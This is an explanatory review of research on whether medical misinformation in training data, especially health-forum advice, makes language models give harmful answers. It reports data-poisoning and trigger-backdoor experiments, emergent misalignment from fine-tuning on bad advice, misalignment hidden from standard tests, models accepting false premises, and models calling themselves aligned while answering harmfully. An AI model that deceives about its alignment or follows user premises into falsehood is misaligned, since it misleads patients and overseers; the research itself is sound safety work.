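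The supporting ratio is the number of supporting documents divided by the number that take a side:

supporting ratio = *s* / (*s* + *a*)

Here *s* is the number of supporting documents in the sample and *a* is the number against. The researchers estimated the number of supporting documents in the whole corpus by multiplying the share of supporting documents in the sample, now including the unclear ones, the share of scanned documents with the keywords close together, and the number of documents containing both keywords.

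Suppose 200,000 documents contain both words. The researchers scan 400 and find 100 (25%) where the words are close together. GPT-4o labels 20 of these as supporting, 40 as opposing and 40 as unclear. The supporting ratio, which excludes unclear documents, is 20/60, or 33%. The estimated number of supporting documents is 20% × 25% × 200,000 = 10,000.

The table shows the results, ordered by each claim's ratio in Dolma. C4 predates the pandemic, so it has no documents about COVID-19.

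| Claim | Ratio in Dolma | Ratio in C4 | Ratio in RedPajama | Supporting documents in Dolma (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% | 330 |
| Fluoride in water raises cancer risk | 61% | 75% | 56% | 5,000 |
| Gerson therapy (a diet with coffee enemas) treats cancer | 52% | 50% | 57% | 7,200 |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 54% | 47% | 1,800 |
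| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 44% | 25% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 30% | – | 35% | 27,000 |
| Masks lower oxygen levels | 29% | 0% | 33% | 390 |
| Chelation treats autism | 23% | 44% | 24% | 990 |
| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 19% | 0% | 780 |
| 5G causes COVID-19 | 13% | – | 4% | 7,000 |
| "Miracle mineral solution" (a bleach) treats autism | 6% | 58% | 5% | 120 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% | 330 |

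The claim that vaccines cause autism has by far the most supporting documents, but Dolma also contains roughly 100,000 documents against it. Magnet therapy has only about 330 documents in its favour and 170 against. Few people refute it, so a model trained on Dolma learns about it mostly from documents written by people who believe in it or sell magnets.

None of the three models with searchable corpora (Alpaca, Flan T5 and OLMo Instruct) denied the claims about magnets and fluoride, which had the highest ratios overall. This fits the earlier point about errors that most pages share. It also suggests that lesser-known errors are the ones to worry about. For example, nobody campaigns for the theory that sitting on cold stone causes piles, but probably few people have published rebuttals of it either.

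Dolma also contains documents that dispute true claims. Of the documents that took a side on the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective, 17% disagreed, mostly because of personal anecdotes.

### How well the ratio predicts a model's errors

To test the link across all twelve claims, Jia and colleagues gave a model 0 points for denying a claim, 1 for a neutral answer and 2 for supporting it, then added the points from both questions. The supporting ratio had a rank correlation of 0.28 with this score (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings). The estimated number of supporting documents had a correlation of −0.20, so models, if anything, denied claims with more supporting documents slightly more often.

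The ratio predicted errors better than the count did, but the paper acknowledges that neither predicted them well. With twelve claims, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so a correlation of 0.28 is compatible with no relationship.

Jia and colleagues also split the claims into halves by ratio. OLMo's average score was 0.33 for the six claims with the lowest ratios and 0.67 for the six with the highest. Those averages come from totals of 2 and 4 points, a difference that a single answer could produce. Alpaca's averages were 0.5 and 1.5, from totals of 3 and 9 points, which is a more convincing difference. Splitting by the number of supporting documents reversed the order for Alpaca and made no difference for OLMo.

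The ratios are imprecise as well. If all 100 sampled documents took a side, sampling error alone would give the 31% for vaccines and autism a range of about 23% to 41%. The actual range is wider because a substantial part of each sample was unclear, often pages with long lists of terms, which left fewer documents to count. The researchers had people check GPT-4o's grading of models' answers, but they describe no human check of its document labels.

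A test of clinical shorthand in the same paper gives stronger evidence that the content of a corpus matters. The more documents in a corpus used an abbreviation in its medical sense, the more often models interpreted it correctly, with rank correlations from 0.56 to 0.72. For example, every model with a searchable corpus failed on BRBPR ("bright red blood per rectum"), which appeared over 33,000 times in the hospital notes the researchers used but in only about 370 documents in Dolma.

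Shorthand may show a clearer pattern because it had far more test items and because people rarely disagree about what an abbreviation means. A model's response to a disputed claim depends on documents from both sides and on anything developers did in post-training to discourage false medical statements.

### Where the supporting documents came from

Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sources of the supporting documents in Dolma into nine types, including patient forums. The documents came primarily from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, with blogs and commercial sites the most common. Very few came from research papers, medical encyclopedias or forums for clinicians. Jia and colleagues put patient forums in neither group.

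If a developer removed every patient forum from the corpus, most of the documents supporting the best-known medical myths would remain, so strangers' forum posts probably don't fully explain why models learn those myths. Removing forums might also raise the share of documents that support some claims, if forum members argue against those claims more often than commercial sites do.

However, the choice of claims probably made forums look less important. People sell magnets and alternative cancer treatments, and journalists write about vaccines and 5G, so these claims would be expected in shops and newspapers. Advice to stay at home despite three weeks of bleeding doesn't sell anything, so it is less likely to appear there. It is also very hard to find with keywords, because whether "no need to bother a doctor" is dangerous depends on the question it answers. The method can therefore find false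 statements about a treatment or a cause, but not replies that are harmful because they ignore an alarm symptom.

Splitting threads into separate comments, the option that did best in the Dolma comparison, could also cause the search to miss forum text. A comment such as "yes, it happened to my son after his jabs" supports the claim about vaccines and autism, but on its own it contains neither keyword.

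The results for shorthand show that forums' share of the text depends heavily on the subject. For a typical abbreviation, patient forums supplied 1% to 2% of the documents, and research papers supplied a third to a half. But forums supplied 56% for "BM" meaning breast milk, and 61% for "Abx", meaning antibiotics. Patients rarely write in clinical shorthand, so the typical figure almost certainly understates how much they contribute on ordinary subjects. People discuss piles, rashes and feeding a baby at length on forums, while researchers seldom describe them in plain words. Forums could supply a large part of what a model learns about those subjects, but nobody seems to have measured it.

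### Other explanations for the errors

A model can endorse a false claim without having learned it from its corpus. When asked how vaccines contain microchips, Flan T5 gave a technical-sounding explanation, although its pretraining corpus, C4, contained an estimated one document supporting the claim. It denied the claim when asked directly. The model probably continued from the premise in the question, as it would have with a true one. The 10% rate for direct questions is therefore a better guide to errors that models may have absorbed from their corpora, and the additional errors on questions that presuppose a false claim mostly reflect a tendency to accept the user's premise.

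The comparison between claims is also only a correlation. Claims with high ratios differ from the others in ways that could affect the answers. Magnets for arthritis sound less absurd than microchips in vaccines, and developers have more reason to train a model to reject vaccine myths than magnet myths. Either difference could produce the same pattern even if the supporting documents had no effect.

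The study also cannot tie an error to a particular corpus. RedPajama is an open reconstruction of the data Meta used for LLaMA, on which Alpaca is based, so the counts for Alpaca come from a substitute. The corpora also overlap heavily. In the shorthand test, Alpaca's accuracy correlated more strongly with frequencies in Dolma (0.64) than with those in RedPajama (0.56). The counts may therefore measure how common something is on the web in general, which suggests that models learn from the web but doesn't identify the documents responsible.

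Newer models perform much better than all four of these. In the same study, LLaMA 7B correctly interpreted 54% of 100 pieces of shorthand taken from hospital notes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, managed 96%. The researchers did not test Claude on the twelve claims. The developers of the open model *Apertus* (2025) report that it mostly resisted confirming misguided medical beliefs, though less so in languages with little training text, perhaps because rebuttals are scarce in those languages or post-training works less well in them. Tests of current models on false premises better show how often such errors still occur, but most of those models have secret corpora, so a similar count of documents isn't possible.

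### Tracing answers to documents

A more direct approach starts with a model's answer and looks for the text it came from. *RELIANCE*, the study of reproductive health videos, tried this on a small scale. It used OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the training data of the OLMo models, to find documents that shared a string of ten or more words with GPT-4o's responses. The most common sources included health blogs, Wikipedia, news organisations and businesses selling products. Exact matches from reputable medical sources such as the Mayo Clinic were surprisingly rare.

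This agrees with the sources that Jia and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI did not train GPT-4o on OLMo's corpus, and the researchers say the matches don't indicate a causal link. The method is also biased against forums, because forum members use their own words while websites copy stock phrases from one another. A sentence from a health blog may appear in hundreds of places. A model could learn from a thousand threads that bleeding is usually piles, yet produce a sentence that shares no ten-word string with any of them.

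For future work, Jia and colleagues suggest influence functions, which estimate how different a model's output would be if a given document had been left out of its training data. They could in principle detect the influence of a thousand differently worded threads, but only as an estimate. The most reliable test is to change the training data and see whether the model's answers change, as researchers have done by adding false medical text to a corpus.

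## What happens when a model is trained on wrong medical advice?

Adding false medical text to a training corpus makes a model give more harmful answers, even when the false text is a tiny share of the total. Fine-tuning a model on wrong medical advice can also make it give malicious answers on subjects unrelated to medicine. But in most of these experiments, researchers used another language model to write the bad advice. In the few tests with ordinary human text, this spread to other subjects was weak or absent, and none of those tests focused on health forums.

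### False articles in the pretraining corpus

In an early experiment, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023) changed a model directly instead of changing its training text. *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* describes how they altered 1.1% of the weights of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to insert a false medical claim. They tested 1,038 claims, including that insulin treats low blood sugar. Before the change, the model assigned a higher probability to the false statement than to the true one in 2.4% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 99.7% of cases, and in 95% when the researchers reworded the prompt. Its general ability to predict text stayed the same.

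So a model can repeat a false medical claim without any other sign of damage. But the 1.1% is a share of the model's weights, not its training data, so it doesn't show how much bad text would have the same effect.

Alber and colleagues at New York University measured how false medical text in training data affects a model's answers, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They started with the Pile, an open training corpus, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, about 4.5% of the documents in the Pile referred to these topics. The team had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on one of the three fields with them. Models trained on the altered corpora produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

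The team then cut the false text to 0.001% of the training data, and over 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. A model trained on the unaltered corpus also makes mistakes, so the false text can't have caused all of these errors.

The increase over a clean model is more informative. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes the paper's finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8%. If this means 4.8 percentage points, about one extra answer in twenty was harmful. If it means 4.8% of the starting rate, the effect was much smaller, and a rate of 10%, for example, would have risen to about 10.5%.

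The training run was also small. It used 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. By the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, that would suit a model with about 5 billion parameters.

The altered models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so the tests didn't detect the damage. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, calls this unexpected. It seems less surprising if the benchmarks cover all of medicine, because false text about vaccines would change few of the answers. A model might also pick the right option on an exam and still write something dangerous when asked an open question. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that developers shouldn't treat benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety.

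Alber and colleagues also tried to repair the models after training, but neither better prompts nor instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of well-followed instructions) had much effect.

### Does the number of bad documents matter, or their share?

Alber and colleagues used 2,000 false articles in the vaccine experiment. They estimated that a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as in the experiment, would need 40,000 false articles. This assumes that the effect depends on the share of bad text in the training data rather than the amount.

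Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption with a different kind of bad text. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, but with 100, none did. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, so the effect depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data.

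In the experiment, the trigger phrase appeared only in the bad documents, so gibberish always followed it, however much clean text the corpus contained. But "blood in my stool" also appears in plenty of sound documents, which compete with the bad ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 bad posts about piles could corrupt a model of any size.

Suppose 250 posts dismiss the bleeding and 750 pages recommend an examination, so that 25% of the documents on the subject are bad. If a larger corpus has ten times as many sound pages but the same 250 posts, that share falls to about 3%, while all the text containing the trigger phrase would still be bad. The share of bad text on the same subject therefore probably predicts ordinary medical errors better than either the number of bad documents or their share of the whole corpus. Jia and colleagues' comparison of twelve disputed claims is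 weakly consistent with this, since the supporting ratio predicted errors slightly better than the number of supporting documents did.

Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. Bad text may therefore matter less early in training than near the end.

### Varied mistakes and shared mistakes

Forum members make many different mistakes. One person thinks cold stone causes piles, and another blames spicy food. The false articles about vaccines probably had more in common, because a single model wrote them all for the same purpose.

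In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether this matters. The test used mathematics because software can check the answers. Each of 5,000 problems appeared in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched these frequencies would give the correct solution the same probability as all the possible wrong ones combined.

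When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters picked the correct solution 59% of the time. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, models picked the correct one between 43.5% and 48.8% of the time, depending on their size. The models had no preference for the correct solution in that case, and the shortfall below 50% came from differences in length.

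Models filtered random errors only modestly, and those smaller than 86 million parameters showed no filtering in the main test. The result for false rules also has an exception, as models slightly favoured the correct solution over one rule of a different kind.

Varied mistakes are also less likely than a single shared mistake to become the model's most likely answer. Suppose half of all posts on a subject give the right advice and the other half split evenly between ten different errors. A model that matched these frequencies would give the right answer a probability of 50% and each error 5%. If it always gave the most likely answer, it would always be right. If the wrong posts all made the same error, the right and wrong answers would be tied at 50%.

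By analogy, a model might largely discard the theory about cold stone but keep "it's just piles, no need to bother a doctor", because many people make the second mistake in the same way. This is only weak evidence, since small models learning arithmetic and algebra are very different from a chatbot answering a patient.

### Fine-tuning on bad medical advice

A fine-tuning set can consist mostly or entirely of bad examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

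Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that wrong health advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set, then gave the copies 44 new prompts, such as a question about what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

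Wrong advice in every field produced misaligned answers, and correct advice did not. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to find and remove.

Ten of the 44 prompts concerned health, so some of the score for the model trained on wrong health advice may reflect bad answers to other medical questions. But training on wrong advice about cars and careers had a similar effect, so this overlap can't explain the whole result.

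In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in small models. Their training sets contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. Wang and colleagues report that the smallest model had 0.5 billion parameters, and that one with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent.

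Later studies found similar results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 subtly harmful medical answers. Between 21% and 35% of the models' answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good medical answers. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8% of the time (360 of 1,344).

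Asking such a model whether it is aligned isn't a reliable way to find out if it gives harmful answers. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned an open model on six kinds of bad data, including wrong medical advice. Some of the resulting models described themselves as aligned while producing harmful answers.

### Why bad advice spreads to other subjects

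The most plausible explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model already learned to imitate in pretraining. Villains, swindlers and people who give bad advice as a joke all appear in web text, and a model has to represent such characters to predict what they will say next. When fine-tuning rewards wrong medical answers, the model can learn thousands of separate errors, or it can shift towards a character who gives bad advice. That single shift lowers the penalty on all the examples at once, but the character also gives bad advice on subjects other than medicine, such as money or neighbours.

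Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Because the researchers changed the feature directly, these results are better evidence than a correlation that it affects the model's behaviour.

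Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening one of them in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Strengthening a feature linked to the assistant's role cut the rate from 22.9% to 1.7% in a Llama model misaligned by training on wrong medical advice.

If this explanation is right, ordinary forum text should be less likely to make a model malicious. The person who recommended the cream meant well but was wrong. A model trained on many such replies might learn to sound like a confident layperson. A test for malice wouldn't detect this, but the model's advice could still keep a man with three weeks of bleeding from seeing a doctor.

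### How much bad advice it takes

Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 health answers, varying the share that was subtly wrong. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, whereas with insecure code they appeared at 75%. At 5% wrong health answers, the "toxic persona" feature was already more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the test. Wang and colleagues caution that 25% is not a lower bound.

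Other results suggest a higher threshold. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two smaller models on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and found negligible misalignment in both. The difference could come from the models or from the data used to dilute the bad advice. Ordinary chat resembles the test questions more than correct health advice does, so it may directly teach the model how to answer them.

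Mixing harmful training data with harmless data can also hide the misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Insecure code making up only 5% of the training data was enough to cause misalignment when the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling code.

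These experiments did not use medical advice, but they suggest which kinds of questions might reveal the effects of training on bad medical advice. A model trained on a small amount of bad forum advice might do well on neatly worded questions and badly when someone writes like a forum member. This problem would be hard to notice, because developers often test models on neatly worded questions.

The number of bad examples matters too, but good examples seem to offset them when no trigger phrase separates the two. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the set, about 295 examples, had at least as strong an effect. The mixture with 5% wrong health answers contained about as many bad examples (300) but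 also 5,700 correct ones, and training on it produced no misaligned answers. The two experiments used different models and subjects, so this isn't a clean comparison.

Some bad examples also influence a model much more than others. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each one contributed and then retrained the model to check. One selection of 5% of the bad advice led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, and another to only 20%. They did not test medical advice, but if it varies as much, the share of harmful replies on a forum is at best a rough guide to what a model would learn from them.

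### How far good data reverses the effect

Fine-tuning on a small amount of good data can undo most of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After about 120 examples (or 140, going by the stated 35 batches of four), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. With the same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, 0.5% were misaligned.

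The original harmful behavior, writing insecure code, was harder to remove. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. For a medical chatbot, the original behavior matters most. If a model has learned to dismiss alarm symptoms, retraining it on polite examples about other subjects might stop it from praising dictators without changing what it tells a man who reports bleeding.

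This may be why the repairs failed in the experiment with false medical articles. Instruction tuning teaches a model how to respond to people but doesn't necessarily correct each false claim the model learned in pretraining. Training the model on correct answers about the same subjects would be a fairer test of whether it can be repaired.

Further training may not fully remove the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models then did well on standard tests, but some still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the insecure code.

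### Mistakes that people made by accident

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written text, including code with security flaws and poor answers to mathematics questions. As long as the model remained coherent, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. The flawed datasets had only a slightly stronger effect than the sound ones, and not consistently. The "toxic persona" feature was not very active.

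The mathematics results are especially useful because they cover two kinds of wrong answer. Wrong solutions that GPT-4o wrote on request caused clear misalignment, while people's naturally bad solutions did not. A possible reason is that a model told to be wrong leaves signs of intent in its text that are absent from honest human mistakes. But wrong mathematics rarely hurts anyone, so honest mistakes about health could still have a different effect. Wang and colleagues say their results don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data.

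Vetter and colleagues tested human-written web pages that should have been more dangerous. From a million documents, they picked those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment. Many of these documents were about villains and domination. They turned the documents into questions and answers, keeping as much of the original wording as possible. Fine-tuning on the result produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When the same model was fine-tuned on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents, the misalignment rate reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent.

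The study did not establish whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing made the difference. If the format is responsible, forum threads could be riskier than most web text, because they consist of questions and answers. If the phrasing is responsible, posts written by people should be fairly safe, and AI-generated posts on forums would be the greater concern.

Training on popular text can harm a model even when the text contains no medical errors. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) describes a pilot study that continued pretraining models on Twitter (now X) posts that were either short and popular or sensationalist. The models became worse at reasoning and at handling long texts, and they behaved less ethically. Later tuning did not fully repair them.

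This result is another reason not to use popularity as a measure of quality when choosing training text. It doesn't show that upvoted medical replies would cause the same decline, because a short viral post has little in common with a detailed answer about a drug. The paper describes its evidence as initial.

### Comparing these doses with forums

The table lists the main doses. The percentages have different denominators, so a larger number doesn't necessarily mean more bad text.

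| Bad text | Stage | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False articles about vaccines | Pretraining | 0.001% of all tokens | Harmful content rose by 4.8% |
| Gibberish after a trigger phrase | Pretraining | 250 documents | Gibberish after the phrase at every model size |
| Subtly wrong health answers | Fine-tuning | 5% of 6,000 examples | Internal warning sign, no misaligned answers |
| Subtly wrong health answers | Fine-tuning | 25% of 6,000 examples | Some misaligned answers |
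| Bad medical advice and ordinary chat | Fine-tuning | 50% of examples | Negligible misalignment in two models |
| Subtly harmful medical answers | Fine-tuning | All of 5,400 examples | 21% to 35% of answers misaligned |

On the Polish stomach and bowel forum, 4.4% of replies were harmful. This figure can't be compared directly with the dangerous dose of 0.001% in the first row, which is a share of an entire corpus rather than of one forum's replies.

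The gap between harmful forum advice and the false vaccine articles is much smaller when both are measured as a share of the training corpus. Harmful forum advice made up an estimated 0.02% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, roughly 20 times the false articles' share of 0.001%. However, the false articles were all about vaccines, while forum advice covers every illness. If the harmful advice were spread evenly over 1,000 subjects, each would get 0.00002% of the corpus, a fiftieth of the false vaccine articles' share.

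A better comparison uses the share of text on the same subject that is harmful. Forums supply roughly 9% of the health text in a web corpus. If 4.4% of that is harmful, harmful forum advice makes up about 0.4% of all health text, close to the 0.5% that Alber and colleagues used in their first tests. The share could be higher for everyday complaints that people mostly discuss on forums. If forums supplied half the text about piles, harmful forum advice would make up 2.2% of it.

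Forum errors may therefore be common enough that they could plausibly make a model's medical answers worse. Sound text elsewhere in the corpus wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the false articles had an effect even though at least 99% of the text in the targeted field was unaltered. But forum errors vary more than the false articles did, and other members sometimes correct them in the same thread. The experiment also measured the effect of adding misinformation to the Pile, not the effect of any errors it already contained.

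For fine-tuning, the fairest comparison is a developer who trains directly on forum replies. On the Polish forum, 7.5% of the replies that addressed the problem were harmful, which is between the 5% and 25% doses. On the defibrillator board, 24% of the advice was inappropriate, close to the higher dose. These comparisons are better treated as a worst case in which the bad advice is malicious, because the thresholds come from answers that a model wrote to be wrong.

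None of these experiments separated answers that state something false from answers that ignore an alarm symptom, so we don't know whether models learn both equally easily.

None of them trained matched models with and without real health forum text either. Vetter and colleagues write that the direct test of their own web pages would be to add or remove documents during pretraining, but this was beyond their computing budget. Two models would not be enough to isolate the effect of bad advice, because removing forums also removes sound advice and patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Adding a third model, trained on the same threads without the harmful replies, would show how much of the difference came from those replies.

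## Do current models give better medical advice than forums, and are their errors inherited?

Recent models probably give better medical advice than most forum replies, including those from members tagged as physicians. Most of the models' remaining errors don't look like copied forum advice. For example, models often go along with a patient's false assumption even when researchers have told them it is false. Bad home remedies are the errors most likely to come from training text, but nobody has traced them to forums.

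### ChatGPT and physicians on r/AskDocs

The best-known comparison tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on r/AskDocs in October 2022 and put them to ChatGPT that December. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without being told which one came from ChatGPT.

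The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On a five-point quality scale, ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.13 and the physicians' averaged 3.26. The evaluators rated 27.2% of the physicians' answers less than acceptable, compared with 2.6% of ChatGPT's.

Accuracy was only one part of the quality score, so this doesn't establish that ChatGPT was more accurate. ChatGPT's answers were also longer, averaging 211 words against the physicians' 52. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 62.0%. The evaluators were also co-authors of the study, and they may have recognized ChatGPT's answers by their style.

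One person asked about the risk of dying after swallowing a toothpick. ChatGPT replied that if there were no symptoms, it was "safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed. That is doubtful, since a toothpick can pierce the bowel days later. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the physician's, and they rated its quality 4.67 out of 5 on average.

ChatGPT did better with a question similar to the one in the invented thread, from someone who had a painful swelling and had noticed blood after wiping. The physician suggested an infected cyst and recommended seeing a doctor. ChatGPT also told the person to see a doctor as soon as possible, and listed possible causes from haemorrhoids to anal cancer.

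Laypeople also preferred ChatGPT's answers when *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample, rating them higher for quality, empathy and trust. Participants gave the highest empathy ratings to answers written by ChatGPT but labeled as a physician's. These ratings are weak evidence of safety, since most laypeople can't check whether a medical answer is correct.

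ChatGPT's advantage seems to depend on how difficult the questions are. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, health professionals asked about complex drug treatments, and ChatGPT's answers contained wrong information three to eight times as often as physicians' answers did. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, which used general questions about weight-loss surgery, chatbots' answers were more accurate than those of a group of experts, and fewer were misleading or potentially harmful. Most forum questions are probably closer to these general ones.

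### Newer models on forum questions

The closest thing to an update is *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, which appeared in October 2026. It used the 50 latest health questions on r/AskDocs as of 3 June 2025, each with its most upvoted reply from a member tagged as a physician. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions in August 2025. Four medical practitioners then rated all 150 answers on ten criteria, including accuracy and safety, which were not separate criteria in the study by Ayers and colleagues.

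Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% positive ratings on every criterion except references. GPT-5 did so on seven of the ten criteria, falling short on references, empathy and recognising uncertainty. The physician-tagged replies received at least 45% negative ratings on nine criteria, and did significantly worse than the models on everything except references.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The rating on each criterion reflected the answer's most serious limitation, so a volunteer's two-line reply could lose marks for what it left out. The researchers also kept each answer's formatting, which would have made the Reddit replies easy to spot. They included those replies as examples of what people find online, not as a measure of how well physicians perform.

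Neither r/AskDocs study included replies from laypeople, who write much of the advice on most forums. Expertise was the strongest predictor of answer quality across nine question-and-answer sites, so the models probably outperform typical forum replies by more than they outperform replies from tagged physicians. But nobody seems to have tested this with a recent model.

### How often models give unsafe answers

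A model can give better medical advice than a forum and still be dangerous. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, put 222 common questions to four public chatbots, nearly all between September and December 2024. One physician judged all four answers to each question without knowing which chatbot had written them. An answer counted as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it, and as problematic if it fell below the standard of a specialist's written reply for any reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 5.0% of answers unsafe and 21.6% problematic. GPT-4o had the most unsafe answers (13.5%), and Meta's Llama had the most problematic ones (43.2%).

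The chatbots' rates of unsafe answers are similar to the rate on the Polish stomach and bowel forum, where 7.5% of relevant replies were harmful. But a chatbot usually gives many recommendations in one answer, and a single bad one was enough to make the answer unsafe. If each recommendation had a 1% chance of being unsafe, an answer with ten recommendations would be unsafe about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99^10), compared with 1% for a reply with only one.

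The physicians also had to imagine who might be asking, because the questions were as short as "How do I get rid of my headache?" They marked down advice to give water to a constipated child because the child might be under six months old. The Polish raters could read the asker's own post.

In OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of test conversations released in 2025, a grader compares each answer with criteria that clinicians wrote for that conversation. Draelos and colleagues object that a model loses marks for unsafe advice only if a clinician thought to list that advice beforehand. In their own study, Llama suggested using tweezers to remove playdough from a child's ear, which could perforate the eardrum. A fixed list would miss this error unless someone had foreseen it. A high score on HealthBench is therefore better evidence that a model covers the expected points than that it avoids unexpected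 dangers.

Emergencies have received the most attention. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool in January 2026, days after its release. According to their log, it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. They wrote 60 case descriptions, presented each in 16 variants, and asked the tool to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

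The widely quoted finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated 52% of emergencies comes from 33 of 64 answers about only two conditions. The tool underestimated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. The researchers later added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and the tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about these conditions. One reviewer pointed out that the variants of each case barely changed the tool's recommendations, so the study's 960 answers amount to far fewer independent tests.

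The prompt also made the tool pick one letter even if it would normally have asked a question first. In a real conversation, it might have asked how the asthma attack was developing. But real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than these cases did, so the tool could perform worse with them.

ChatGPT Health was too cautious about minor problems. It recommended a doctor in 65% of its answers about cases that a patient could safely monitor at home. For one of these cases, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, it recommended more urgent care than the reference standard in 31 of 32 answers. The forum reply to the man with piles gave the opposite advice, that there was "no need to bother a doctor". This contrast suggests that such bad advice, however common on forums, doesn't necessarily carry over to a finished product.

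### Signs that an error is inherited

An error is inherited if a model makes it because people made it in the training text. None of these studies examined the models' training text, so any evidence of inheritance is indirect. An inherited error should resemble something people often write, and the model should make it even if the user hasn't suggested it. It should also tend to appear in several models, because developers train them on much the same web pages.

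Nine of the 222 questions got a problematic answer from all four chatbots that Draelos and colleagues tested. If the chatbots' failures had been independent, there would have been about two such questions (222 × 0.216 × 0.275 × 0.315 × 0.432). But the correlations between the failures of pairs of chatbots were only 0.26 to 0.38, so they usually failed on different questions.

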